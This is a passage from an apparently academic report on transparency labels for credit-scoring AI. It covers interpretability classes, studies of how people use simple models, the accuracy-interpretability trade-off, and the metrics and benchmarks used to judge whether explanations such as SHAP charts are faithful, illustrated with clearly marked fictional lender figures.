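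The condition about inputs closes a loophole. A's vendor could shorten the table from eight rows to two by replacing most of the inputs with a "behaviour score" from another company. The officer could still add up the points, but if the behaviour score came from a neural network, the table would no longer show the difficult part of the decision. A vendor should therefore have to classify the whole chain from the applicant's data to the decision. Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies, so this requirement would affect real products.

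The classes leave out algorithmic transparency, which doesn't affect what an applicant can learn from A's table. It matters to an auditor who wants to know whether retraining next year could produce a very different model, and it can go in the longer card.

### What people make of simple models

These classes are based on arithmetic and common sense, and experiments with people complicate them. The doctoral thesis *Algorithmic Decision-Making Facilities* (Herm, 2023) reports a study, conducted with three co-authors, of how understandable people find different models. Textbooks often draw a smooth curve on which models become steadily less explainable as they become more accurate. The study tested that curve with medical students, recruited as future users of diagnostic systems. One group of 100 saw models that predicted heart disease from a table of 303 patients with 13 facts about each,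 and another group of 101 saw models that looked for brain tumours in MRI scans. Each student saw how five models presented a prediction, without any added explainer and without being told the models' accuracy, and rated the quality of the explanation from 1 to 7.

| Model | Heart disease: median rating | Heart disease: accuracy | Brain scans: median rating | Brain scans: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
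| Linear regression | 4 | 63% | 3 | 44% |
| Decision tree | 6 | 74% | 4 | 58% |
| Support vector machine | 3.5 | 82% | 3 | 66% |
| Random forest (100 trees) | 5 | 78% | 4 | 66% |
| Deep neural network | 2 | 84% | 2 | 89% |

(A support vector machine separates two groups of cases by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A random forest lets many decision trees vote.)

Herm concludes that explainability falls into three groups rather than along a smooth scale. By median rating, the tree-based models come first, linear regression and the support vector machine second, and the neural network last. This is good evidence against ranking model families on a fine scale, and it fits a label with a few coarse classes. But Herm's groups differ from the classes proposed above, because the students rated a forest of 100 trees higher than a linear regression, although nobody could work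 through the forest by hand. They were judging how good an explanation looked, and branching diagrams look like reasoning. If such ratings determined a model's class, B's vendor could earn a better one by showing applicants a single attractive tree out of 400.

The brain scans also support the condition about inputs. The median for decision trees dropped from 6 to 4 when the inputs changed from medical facts to pixels. No doctor can use the answer to a question such as "is pixel 20,114 brighter than 0.6?", even though the question is simple.

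Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured people's behaviour rather than their opinions. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

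In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. Those who saw the two-input model with its weights guessed best. Those who saw all eight weights guessed worst, even worse than those who saw no weights. System A also has eight inputs. Its table spares the reader any multiplication, which should help, but the result suggests that people may still struggle to use a model that fits on a page.

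Understanding the simple model didn't lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than others followed those of the eight-input model with hidden weights, although they would have done better on average by accepting them unchanged. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 people and ordinary American prices gave the same result.

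Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment, and two further experiments support this. When 1,000 participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. In the last experiment, with 800 people, the disadvantage returned, except among those who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. A loan officer with A's table might likewise be so busy adding up points that she fails to notice that a 35-year-old applicant is listed as having spent 40 years in the current job. A warning about unusual files, or a habit of reading the file before the score, would address this without a more complicated model.

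The experiments covered one task, one kind of model and lay participants, so the size of the effect may not carry over to lending. They do show that a label should not present "interpretable as a whole" as a promise of better decisions. They also show an advantage of readable models, whose weaknesses can be found by inspection. The researchers could design the trap because they had read the weights and seen how much an extra bathroom counted, and an auditor could search A's table for similar weaknesses in an afternoon.

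A vendor would have to test people on a model to check whether it deserves its class, and there is no fixed procedure for doing so. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far people's guesses were from the model's output. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions that asked people for a formula's output and how it behaved when one variable changed. For A, it would be enough to give 50 applicants the table and an invented file, and count how many correctly work out whether the file reaches 60 points.

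### Do interpretable models predict less accurately?

The lender would have no reason to consider B if A predicted defaults equally well, but many people assume that it cannot. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) describes logistic regression as highly interpretable but possibly less accurate, and tree ensembles as hard to interpret but popular because they predict better. This trade-off directly affects American lenders because regulators require them to give refused applicants specific reasons.

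Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She argues that simple models often do as well as complicated ones when data come in well-organised tables with meaningful inputs. She adds that people who can read a model also notice and fix errors in the data, which can improve accuracy over several rounds of work. A few good examples are enough to show that the trade-off isn't necessary, but they don't show whether it exists in a particular buyer's data.

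Most of the evidence from tabular data supports Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites older work in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested newer models more rigorously, comparing seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned each model thoroughly, with 68,500 runs in total, and found no strict trade-off. Their finding about accuracy is firmer than their judgement of interpretability, which they based on inspecting the models' visual output. Billa and colleagues object that the study's interpretability criteria led to odd results, such as a low rank for decision trees.

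*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) pooled results from 143 papers and 430 datasets. On average, GAMs and neural networks did not differ significantly on any of the three performance measures it analysed. However, neural networks are not the strongest models for tabular data. The same review cites studies in which tree-based methods such as random forests and boosting outperformed them, and the lender's alternative to A is a set of boosted trees.

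The alternatives to directly understandable models are also improving. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that learn in advance from huge numbers of artificial tables and can then make predictions on a new one. *OmniTabBench* (2026) includes one of them, TabPFN, among eight models chosen for performing at or near the best level on tables. Evidence that directly understandable models match the ordinary neural networks in earlier studies does not show that they match tabular foundation models.

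Interpretable models also differ in how well they predict. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. When the task was to predict a number, the methods ranked clearly, with explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, at the top and plain linear models near the bottom. When the task was to sort cases into two groups, as in predicting default, explainable boosting machines had only a slight lead and most of the others overlapped in performance. No property of the datasets reliably predicted which method would do best, so a lender has to try several models on its own loans. The study included no uninterpretable models, so it cannot settle the dispute with Rudin's opponents.

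It also found that searching for the smallest good decision tree produced clearly smaller trees than the standard method, with nearly the same accuracy, but took about a hundred times as long to train. The extra training time hardly matters for a scorecard that a lender updates once a year, but it could determine which method to choose for a system that retrains every few minutes.

*General Pitfalls* recommends starting with a simple model, using GAMs as an intermediate step, and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity. The lender could ask its vendors to do this. Suppose, again with fictional figures, that each model approves 6,000 past applicants, and that 276 of those approved by A default, compared with 260 for a GAM with eight curves and one two-input table, and 258 for B. B would prevent 18 defaults compared with A, which might justify a model that nobody can read, but only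 two compared with the GAM. A vendor that offers only A and B hides this more useful comparison, and a label entry for the accuracy of the best interpretable alternative would reveal it.

### Images and language

Almost all of this evidence comes from tabular data. In Herm's heart data, only linear regression was significantly less accurate than the other models. But the 303 patients were split into 15 test groups of about 20, so even a ten-point gap between the decision tree and the neural network could fail to reach statistical significance. On the brain scans, the neural network was clearly the most accurate, at 89%, compared with 66% for the next best model. Linear regression was right 44% of the time, less often than always answering "no tumour", which would have been right in about 55% of cases.

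This comparison is somewhat unfair to the simple models, because they had to work on raw pixels. A scorecard could instead use named features measured by a radiologist, such as the size and edge of a bright region. But someone has to know which features matter, and if a neural network does the measuring, it would count as part of the model under the classes above. Lipton warns that insisting on transparent models to win doctors' trust in the short term could get in the way of better health care in the long term, and this concern is reasonable for scans.

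Language is even harder for interpretable models to handle. A scorecard could sort emails by counting certain words, but no interpretable model can read a loan application with its attached letters and write a sensible reply. A buyer who uses System C for that task therefore gives up no interpretability, while one who uses it only to decide on eight numbers in a form gives up a great deal. The model class is the same in both cases, which is a reason to print the type of input data beside it.

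### Would readable neurons change the class?

A neural network consists of neurons, small units that each add up weighted signals and pass on a result. In the table of families above, the entry for whether a neural network's parts have a meaning is "not by design". The usual view has been that a single neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated things. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduces its research on the subject in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* by saying that nobody really knows how large language models work internally.

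In 2026 several researchers challenged the usual view of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as good as sparse autoencoders at describing a model's activity with few active parts. Sparse autoencoders are additional networks that researchers train to split this activity into more meaningful units. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are mostly understandable. Counting each neuron's positive and negative signals separately, he estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

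If these findings hold up across models, they weaken the claim that the parts of a neural network have no meaning, but they don't make the network simulatable. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons of this kind in each, about 459,000 in total. Reading a one-minute description of each neuron would take more than ten months nonstop, and if Cammarata's estimate applied to this model, some 46,000 descriptions would still be missing or unclear. Decomposability in Lipton's sense also covers the calculations, so a reader would need to know how the neurons combine as well as what each one does.

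System C would therefore stay in the class "not directly interpretable". A loan officer cannot follow a decision through thousands of neurons, even well-labelled ones. The auditor could gain more, because a specialist using tools built on this research might check whether neurons that respond to an applicant's age or nationality contributed to a refusal. The result would be an added explanation and, like B's bar chart, would need evidence that it was faithful to the model.

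## How the quality of an explanation is measured

It is hard to test whether an explanation is faithful because there is usually no correct explanation to compare it with. The lender can check the accuracy of System B, the 400 boosted trees, by waiting to see which borrowers default, but it has no such check for B's bar chart. Even someone who inspected every tree in the vendor's files would not know which eight bars correctly sum up all 400 for one applicant. Researchers have therefore invented hundreds of indirect measurements, and the same chart can score well on one and badly on another.

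### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) examined 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three supported its method only with a few example explanations that seemed to make sense, and only one in five tested its explanations with users.

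Examples show whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it fits what people expect. Suppose B's chart puts years in the current job at the top and the loan officer finds this odd. B may have learned a false pattern from bad data, so that the chart accurately reflects a fault in B, or B may be fine and the explainer wrong. The officer can't tell which from the chart. A sensible-looking chart is no more reliable, since a poor explainer could put missed payments at the top while B relies on something else. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) sets out the four combinations of a sound or flawed model with a faithful or unfaithful explanation. Judging by appearance leads to the right conclusion in only one of them.

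Nauta and colleagues repeat a warning that some heat maps meant to explain an image classifier look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has no connection with the classifier. Someone who sees the outline of a bird highlighted will readily believe that the model recognised the bird by its shape.

### Twelve properties and 41 groups of metrics

Researchers have to decide which qualities of an explanation matter before they can measure them. Nauta and colleagues proposed twelve, known as the Co-12 properties because their names begin with "co". Christin Seifert, a co-author of the paper, had proposed consumer labels for machine learning in 2019. The table applies the properties to B's chart.

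| Concerns | Property | Meaning for B's bar chart |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The bars reflect what B computes |
| Content | Completeness | The bars cover all of what drives the estimate |
| Content | Consistency | The same application always gets the same chart |
| Content | Continuity | Similar applications get similar charts |
| Content | Contrastivity | The chart shows why B gave this result and not another |
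| Content | Covariate complexity | The bars stand for simple things, such as income, and not for products of several inputs |
| Presentation | Compactness | The chart is short |
| Presentation | Composition | The format and order suit the content |
| Presentation | Confidence | The chart shows how certain the result is |
| User | Context | The chart meets the needs of the person reading it |
| User | Coherence | The chart agrees with what the reader already knows |
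| User | Controllability | The reader can change something and see what happens |

Correctness means the same as faithfulness, and consistency and continuity together make up stability. Coherence means plausibility, and the scheme lists it separately from correctness.

Researchers still use the scheme. *EXCODER* (2026), which concerns explanations for data recorded over time, uses it to choose tests for five of the properties. *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (2023), by Le, Nauta and colleagues, examined 17 software toolkits containing 86 metrics and found that no toolkit covered more than six properties. None had a metric for covariate complexity, composition, confidence, context or controllability. Of these, context and controllability would matter most to a refused applicant who wants to know what to do next.

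Dembinsky and colleagues started from the metrics instead. Their review of the evaluation of explainable AI, which they call VXAI, first appeared as a preprint in June 2025. They read 866 papers in full, kept the 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. The groups serve seven goals: fidelity (which combines correctness and completeness), continuity, consistency, plausibility, brevity, efficiency, and the ability to produce an explanation for every case. The review leaves out context and controllability because it covers only metrics that work without human participants.

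Fidelity gets the most attention, with 18 groups measuring it directly. The amount of evidence behind the groups is uneven. Half are based on five publications or fewer, and eight on only one. Only two groups have a documented use for written explanations such as those of System C, the language model.

The review also sorts metrics by how much they interfere with the system. Some use only the explanation, while others require observing the model or changing its inputs. More invasive ones require altering the model or using specially built data. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that only the less invasive metrics measure how good explanations are where people use them, while the others test the explanation method in general. A label describes a product, so B's vendor cannot rely on a general test of SHAP, the method behind the chart.

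### The main families of metrics

In the formulas below, *f* is the model, *x* an application and *e*(*x*) its explanation, a list with one score per input. The last column gives the number of publications that Dembinsky and colleagues list for each group.

| Family | Formula | Better | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of a surrogate *g* with the model | Cases where *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) ÷ all cases | Higher | 34 |
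| Deletion curve | Average of (*s*ₖ₋₁ + *s*ₖ) ÷ 2 over all steps, where *s*ₖ is the model's output after removal of the *k* most important inputs | Lower | 75, with insertion |
| Agreement with a known ground truth | Truly influential inputs that *e*(*x*) ranks at the top ÷ all truly influential inputs | Higher | 119 |
| Change under small input changes | Largest value of distance(*e*(*x*), *e*(*x*′)) ÷ distance(*x*, *x*′) for any *x*′ close to *x* | Lower | 19 |
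| Sensitivity to randomised weights | Similarity between *e*(*x*) for the real model and *e*(*x*) for a copy with random weights | Lower | 5 |
| Size | Number of inputs whose score exceeds a threshold | Lower | 51 |

Surrogate agreement applies when the explanation is a small model. Suppose B's vendor offers a decision tree with 16 leaves as a summary of B, and the two agree on 940 of 1,000 applications. If B approves 900 of the 1,000, a tree that approved everybody would agree on 900, so the vendor should report approvals and refusals separately. If the tree matches 885 of the 900 approvals but only 55 of the 100 refusals, it is little use to a refused applicant. (These figures, like all those for the lender, are fictional.) A surrogate can also reach the same decisions for different reasons, for example by using savings where B uses income. Methods such as LIME choose their surrogate for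 its close fit to the model, so agreement is informative mainly when it is tested on fresh cases.

To test an explainer against a known answer, or ground truth, researchers may generate artificial data in which only certain inputs affect the outcome, or apply the explainer to a model that people can read. B's vendor could run its explainer on System A, the scorecard, and compare the bars with the points table. If the explainer failed there, nobody should trust it on B. Success would be weaker evidence that it works on B, because A only adds up points, whereas B's inputs interact.

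Of the 119 publications on ground-truth data, 69 rely on human judgement for the correct answer. For example, people might mark the part of a photograph that shows the dog, and researchers then check whether the heat map covers it. This measures plausibility, because if a model recognises dogs by the grass around them, an accurate heat map would highlight the grass and score badly. A vendor who reports "92% agreement with ground truth" should therefore have to state the source of the ground truth. Artificial data have a similar but milder weakness, because the model may have reached the right answer in a way the designers didn't intend.

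The test with small input changes would catch a chart that moved missed payments from first place to fourth when an applicant's income rose by 1%. But if that 1% takes the applicant across a threshold in one of B's trees and the estimate jumps, a faithful chart should change sharply too. Some versions of the metric avoid penalizing such a chart by considering only input changes that leave the prediction the same. Repeating the explanation for an identical application is a separate test, and it matters only for explainers with a random element. An explainer that gave every applicant the same chart would pass both tests, so stability is of little use without faithfulness.

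Randomising the weights can reveal explanations that have nothing to do with the model. The tester replaces a neural network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer or all at once, and explains the same case again. If the heat map hardly changes, it cannot have depended on what the network learned. An edge detector would fail this test because its output depends only on the image. B has no such weights, but the vendor could shuffle the values at the ends of its trees instead. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can change with the model and still misrepresent it.

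The easiest property to measure is size, the number of inputs that have scores. In the earlier SHAP example, only missed payments (6.5 points) and debt (3.5) had scores, so the size was two. A count ignores how evenly the scores are spread, so some researchers use entropy instead: −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each input's share of the total. Entropy is 0 when one input has the whole total and about 2.08 when eight inputs share it equally. In the example, it is 0.65. Low entropy means that the scores are concentrated on a few inputs, which may or may not be the right ones.

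### A deletion test on one applicant

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the deletion and insertion metrics in *RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers. For deletion, the tester blanks out pixels, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the ranking is right, confidence drops steeply and the area under the confidence curve is small. Insertion starts with an empty or blurred picture and adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is better, as *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) explains. Deletion tests whether the top-ranked inputs are necessary for the result, and insertion tests whether they are enough to produce it. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) extends both metrics to models that predict a number, as B does.

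A second applicant has large debts, five missed payments, six recent credit applications and only one year of credit history. B estimates her chance of default at 0.80. Two explainers, X and Y, identify the same three inputs as most important but rank them differently. X ranks debt first, then missed payments, then length of credit history, while Y ranks length of credit history first, then debt, then missed payments.

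B requires a value for every input, so the vendor has to overwrite an input rather than leave it out. The vendor replaces it with zero in the first test and with the average for past applicants in the second.

| Replacement value | Explainer | Start | One input removed | Two removed | Three removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | X | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.467 |
| Zero | Y | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.583 |
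| Average | X | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.617 |
| Average | Y | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.533 |

The first area is the average height of X's curve over its three steps: (0.80 ÷ 2 + 0.50 + 0.35 + 0.30 ÷ 2) ÷ 3 = 0.467. A smaller area is better, so X scores better on the first test and Y on the second, although both tests use the same model, applicant and explanations.

Unnatural inputs cause part of the reversal. When Y's first step sets the credit history to zero, it creates a person who has never borrowed but has missed five payments. B's training data included nobody like this, so its estimate of 0.75 for her means little. Zero is also close to the true value of one year, so setting the input to zero would barely change the estimate even if B relied heavily on it. For the same reason, a black baseline barely changes a fracture on an X-ray, which is already dark. Replacing the one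 year with the average of, say, 11 years changes the input much more, and the estimate drops to 0.60.

Correlated inputs account for the rest. People with large debts also tend to have applied for credit recently. When X's first step replaces her debt with the average, her six recent applications are still a sign of heavy borrowing, so the estimate falls only to 0.70. A debt of zero is unusual and favourable enough to outweigh them, so the estimate falls to 0.50.

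The first test compares the applicant with someone who has no debts and no history, and the second compares her with an average applicant, so neither winner is the true one. The second test is fairer for this product because B's chart also uses the average of past applicants as its comparison group. But this example covers only one applicant, and a vendor would have to average the areas over many.

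The choice between deletion and insertion can also change which method scores best. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion is the better measure because it starts from the real image and its early steps stay close to it, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary black image. It also finds that deletion gives better scores to sharply focused heat maps, while insertion gives better scores to more spread-out ones. The argument about starting points is good, but the paper also proposes its own method, which does best on deletion.

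### What retraining and better replacement values repair

One way to avoid the problem of unnatural inputs is to retrain the model. In a procedure called Remove and Retrain, the tester deletes the supposedly most important inputs from all the training data, trains a new model on what remains and measures how much accuracy drops. Data with these deletions is not unusual for the new model, because it was trained on such data. However, the procedure tests a different model from the one that made the decision.

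Retraining the model doesn't solve the problem of correlated inputs. If B were retrained without debt, it would rely more on recent credit applications and might predict almost as well as before. The tester would conclude that debt was unimportant, even if the original B depended on it, and an explainer that had correctly ranked debt first would get a bad score. Dembinsky and colleagues add that such tests measure how informative the selected inputs are on average and do not assess the explanation that a particular applicant received.

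The other remedy is to choose more realistic replacement values. The vendor could copy the missing debt figure from a similar past applicant, or estimate it from the current applicant's other seven inputs. The altered file then looks like one that B might receive. But if the other inputs predict debt well, the estimate will be close to her actual debt and the test will have removed almost no information. When inputs move together, it is better to remove them as a group, as testers of image models often do when they blank out whole regions instead of single pixels. The result then applies to borrowing in general and cannot show which of the two inputs B used.

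A vendor could also train B from the start on files with random gaps, so it learns to handle missing values. This makes the deletion test more meaningful, but the vendor has to do it before the product is finished. Dembinsky and colleagues also caution that this training may weaken the link between the test and what the model does.

### Tests with people

None of these metrics measures whether anyone understands the explanation. A widely used scheme by the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim divides evaluation into three levels. Functionally grounded tests, which include all the metrics above, are calculations without participants. In human-grounded tests, lay people do a simplified task, and in application-grounded tests, evaluators observe the intended users, such as loan officers, in their real work.

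*A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith and Langer, 2023) divides evaluations by what they assess: the information in the explanation, the understanding it produces, or a final goal such as trust or better decisions. Success on one doesn't guarantee success on the next. For example, a chart can represent a system faithfully and still confuse its reader. An explanation's size is an unreliable sign of how well people understand it, and people may report that they understand a system but then answer questions about it incorrectly. Trust may also rise merely because there seems to be a reason for the output, which could make a bad explanation look successful.

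*A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) recommends measuring appropriate trust, which is how well users can tell a model's correct predictions from its mistakes and act on the difference. This is more useful than measuring whether users like the explanation. For example, if a model is right about nine loan applicants in ten, a loan officer who accepts all ten results trusts it too much.

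Nauta and colleagues cite critics who believe that user studies favour simple explanations close to what participants expect over those that reflect the model more accurately. But Doshi-Velez and Kim think calculated metrics work best once studies with people have shown that the general type of explanation is understandable. The two kinds of test measure different things. The 31 of 50 applicants who named the main reason for a refusal from B's chart showed that they could read it, but they would have done equally well if the chart were false. On a label, a good result for comprehensibility therefore cannot make up for a missing result for faithfulness.

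### The XAI Evaluation Card

A metric with this many hidden choices needs its own documentation. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), Gipiškis and Kurasova found five recurring problems across eleven surveys of the field. Researchers introduce metrics without stating which property they measure, and report results without the conditions under which they hold. They seldom test how sensitive a new metric is to its settings, rarely discuss disagreements between metrics, and often publish no working software. Gipiškis and Kurasova propose a documentation card with twelve fields in four parts.

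| Part | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name; property measured; level of evaluation in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme |
| Scope and context | Type of model, data and explanation; assumptions |
| Implementation and validation | Available software; evidence that the metric works; gaming risk; known failures |
| Relationships and limitations | Related metrics; what to do when they disagree; limitations |

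Anyone who enters "N/A" has to give a brief reason, a rule that would have cleared up the unexplained entries on Twilio's label. The most original field is for describing gaming risk, meaning how an explanation method could get a good score without being any better.

The card that Gipiškis and Kurasova filled in for the deletion metric confirms several problems from the test on B. The metric measures faithfulness by calculation alone. It assumes that the replacement value is meaningful, and studies have found it highly sensitive to that value. Correlated features can make a good explanation score badly. An explainer could also game the metric by picking inputs whose removal produces especially unnatural data, since the model's confidence would then collapse because the data looks strange. When deletion and insertion disagree, Gipiškis and Kurasova give priority to deletion if the purpose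 is to find the features a model cannot do without, as in a safety audit. They advise against using deletion alone.

The completed card also reverses the direction of its metric. The metric is an area under a curve, where lower is better, but the card says that an explainer that games the metric gets a "high" score and that a good explanation gets an "artificially low" one when features are correlated. A reader who took the card literally would rank explainers in the wrong order. The template needs a field, which it currently lacks, for whether higher or lower scores are better.

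The card is a proposal, published with only this one completed example. It is meant for researchers who invent metrics, so it describes the deletion test in general and not a vendor's particular use of it. B's vendor could link to such a card but would have to add its own replacement value, test cases and results.

### What has to accompany a score on a label

The name of the metric is not enough. Le and colleagues tested this with infidelity, which compares the change in output that an explanation predicts with the change that actually happens:

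infidelity = average of [Δ · *e*(*x*) − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − Δ))]²

Here Δ is a random change to the inputs. Multiplying each part of the change by that input's score and adding up the results gives the predicted effect, and the second term is the actual effect. A perfect explanation has an infidelity of 0. Le and colleagues used integrated gradients to explain how a model classified one handwritten digit, then calculated the explanation's infidelity with four toolkits on their default settings. The results were 1.21, 2.36, 5,735 and 24,780. The toolkits differed mainly in how they changed the image. All four ranked three explanation methods in the same order, so comparisons within one toolkit can still be useful. Le and colleagues ask researchers to report the toolkit, its version and the settings.

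Even a fully documented score is hard to interpret on its own. Löfström and colleagues searched fifteen surveys and found no threshold for an acceptable explanation. Four years later, Dembinsky and colleagues found few metrics with clear thresholds. They recommend comparing an explanation's score with that of a random or very simple explanation, and using several metrics with different settings.

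In B's faithfulness test, the longest bar picked out the most influential input 83% of the time. With eight inputs, a random choice would succeed in 12.5% of cases. A more demanding comparison is an "explainer" that names missed payments every time, because missed payments often are the main reason. If it were right in 58% of cases, the chart's real achievement would be the difference between 58% and 83%. A complete fictional entry would look like this:

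| Information | Entry for System B | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Faithfulness | Label |
| Test | How often removing the input with the longest bar changes the estimate most; higher is better | Label |
| Result | 83% | Label |
| Simple comparison | 58% for always naming missed payments; 12.5% for a random choice | Label |
| Replacement value | Average of past applicants: 83%. Value from a similar applicant: 71% | Label, as a range of 71–83% |
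| Model and cases | Version 2.1; 1,000 applications not used in training | Card |
| Software | Toolkit, version and all settings | Card |
| Known weakness | Less reliable when debt or recent credit applications come top, because the two are correlated | Card |

The range matters most when two products have similar scores. If a rival's explainer scored 76% with one replacement value and 80% with the other, the lender would have no good reason to prefer either product. If B's score had fallen to 58% with the second value, the label should not present 83% as evidence that the chart is faithful.

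## How well explanation methods score

In the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026, which explanation method comes first depends on the metric, the data and the model, and good methods often give different reasons for the same decision. These results don't support using a general score for SHAP, the method behind System B's bar chart, in place of the vendor's own tests.

### Tabular data

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison on data like the lender's in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model on each of 32 datasets. They explained a small sample of predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that works on any model) and feature ablation, which replaces one input at a time with its average and records how much the output changes.

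Feature ablation did best on one faithfulness metric, which runs from −1 to 1. In the largest group of results it scored 0.905, against 0.450 for Kernel SHAP and 0.196 for LIME. But this metric, like feature ablation, replaces inputs and measures how the output changes, so the method and the test perform nearly the same calculation. On a second faithfulness metric, which removes inputs in order of importance, the three methods scored almost the same. The ranking was different for stability. When the inputs changed slightly, Kernel SHAP's explanations changed more than six times as much as LIME's.

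LIME's poor faithfulness may be partly due to its settings. Pereira and colleagues gave it 200 altered cases per explanation and a narrow definition of "near", which they suspect can miss much of the model's behaviour. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), another comparison of LIME and SHAP, used 5,000 altered cases.

In two other studies, scores varied with the dataset. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) tested explainers on a neural network for tabular data. LIME scored higher than SHAP on one dataset (0.66 to 0.62), lower on another (0.79 to 0.86) and the same on a third. A random ranking of the inputs scored between 0.56 and 0.65, so a score of 0.66 is much weaker than it looks. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), changing the dataset made far more difference than changing the explainer.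 LIME's faithfulness was 0.711 on California house prices and 0.313 on wine quality, while SHAP's was 0.626 and 0.290.

SHAP seems to do poorly in an older benchmark, *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), which tested six methods on seven real datasets, three of them about credit. For logistic regression, the benchmark compared each explanation with the known correct answer. On home-equity loan applications, a simple gradient method picked exactly the right top inputs (1.000) and LIME came close (0.910). SHAP scored 0.195, barely better than random guessing at 0.149.

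This result is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because SHAP and gradients measure different things. A gradient shows how much the output changes when an input changes a little, which in a linear model reflects the input's weight. SHAP also takes into account how far the applicant is from the average. Suppose System A, the scorecard, gave 2 points for each year in the current job and 1 point for each £1,000 of savings. An applicant has spent an average time in her job but has £12,000 less in savings than the average. Ranked by weight, time in the job comes first. SHAP gives it 0 points and savings −12, which is also correct and probably more useful to her. The benchmark apparently treated the weights as the right answer. Consistent with this, a method that multiplies the gradient by the input's value scored 0.205, almost the same as SHAP.

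Agarwal and colleagues also compared how faithful explanations were for men and for women. They found gaps for several methods, most notably for SHAP and the gradient-times-input method on income data. A label that gave only an average would hide such gaps.

### Images and text

Image benchmarks give conflicting results even when they use the same photographs. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) compared nine methods on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection. On the ResNet50 network, the paper's own method, Ra-NEM, had the highest faithfulness score, 0.607. RISE came second with 0.568 but took about 3,000 times as long, and Gradient SHAP came last with 0.389. Ra-NEM is trained to optimise insertion and deletion scores, so its high faithfulness score is partly a result of its design.

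*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) describes LATEC, a larger benchmark of 17 methods, scored with 20 metrics on photographs, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which represent an object's surface as a set of points. Gradient SHAP, which the paper calls Expected Gradients, was consistently near the top for faithfulness and robustness. On the insertion metric for images, it ranked first and Grad-CAM++ thirteenth, whereas Grad-CAM++ clearly beat it in the 2026 study. The tests differ, because LATEC's ranks combine three datasets and three kinds of network, but both included ImageNet and ResNet50. A buyer who read only one of them would think the matter more settled than it is.

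LATEC also shows that the name "SHAP" alone is little indication of how well a method scores, since Gradient SHAP ranked first on one metric and Kernel SHAP ranked sixteenth on the same metric. LIME ranked last of 17 methods on insertion for images but first of 14 for point clouds. Klein and colleagues advise against using LIME or Kernel SHAP on complex data with very many inputs, but that advice has little bearing on a loan form with eight inputs.

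Klein and colleagues found that, within one type of data, a method's rank usually carried over from one dataset or network to another, which makes the rankings useful for choosing which explainers to try first. The metrics agreed with one another less well. For four of the methods, they agreed significantly better than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases. M4, a benchmark published by Li and colleagues in 2023, averaged a few metrics. Klein and colleagues criticise this practice because the average conceals such disagreements.

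*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) compares explanation methods on satellite images. Occlusion, which covers parts of an image in turn, scored best on one faithfulness metric, while Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT tied for first on another.

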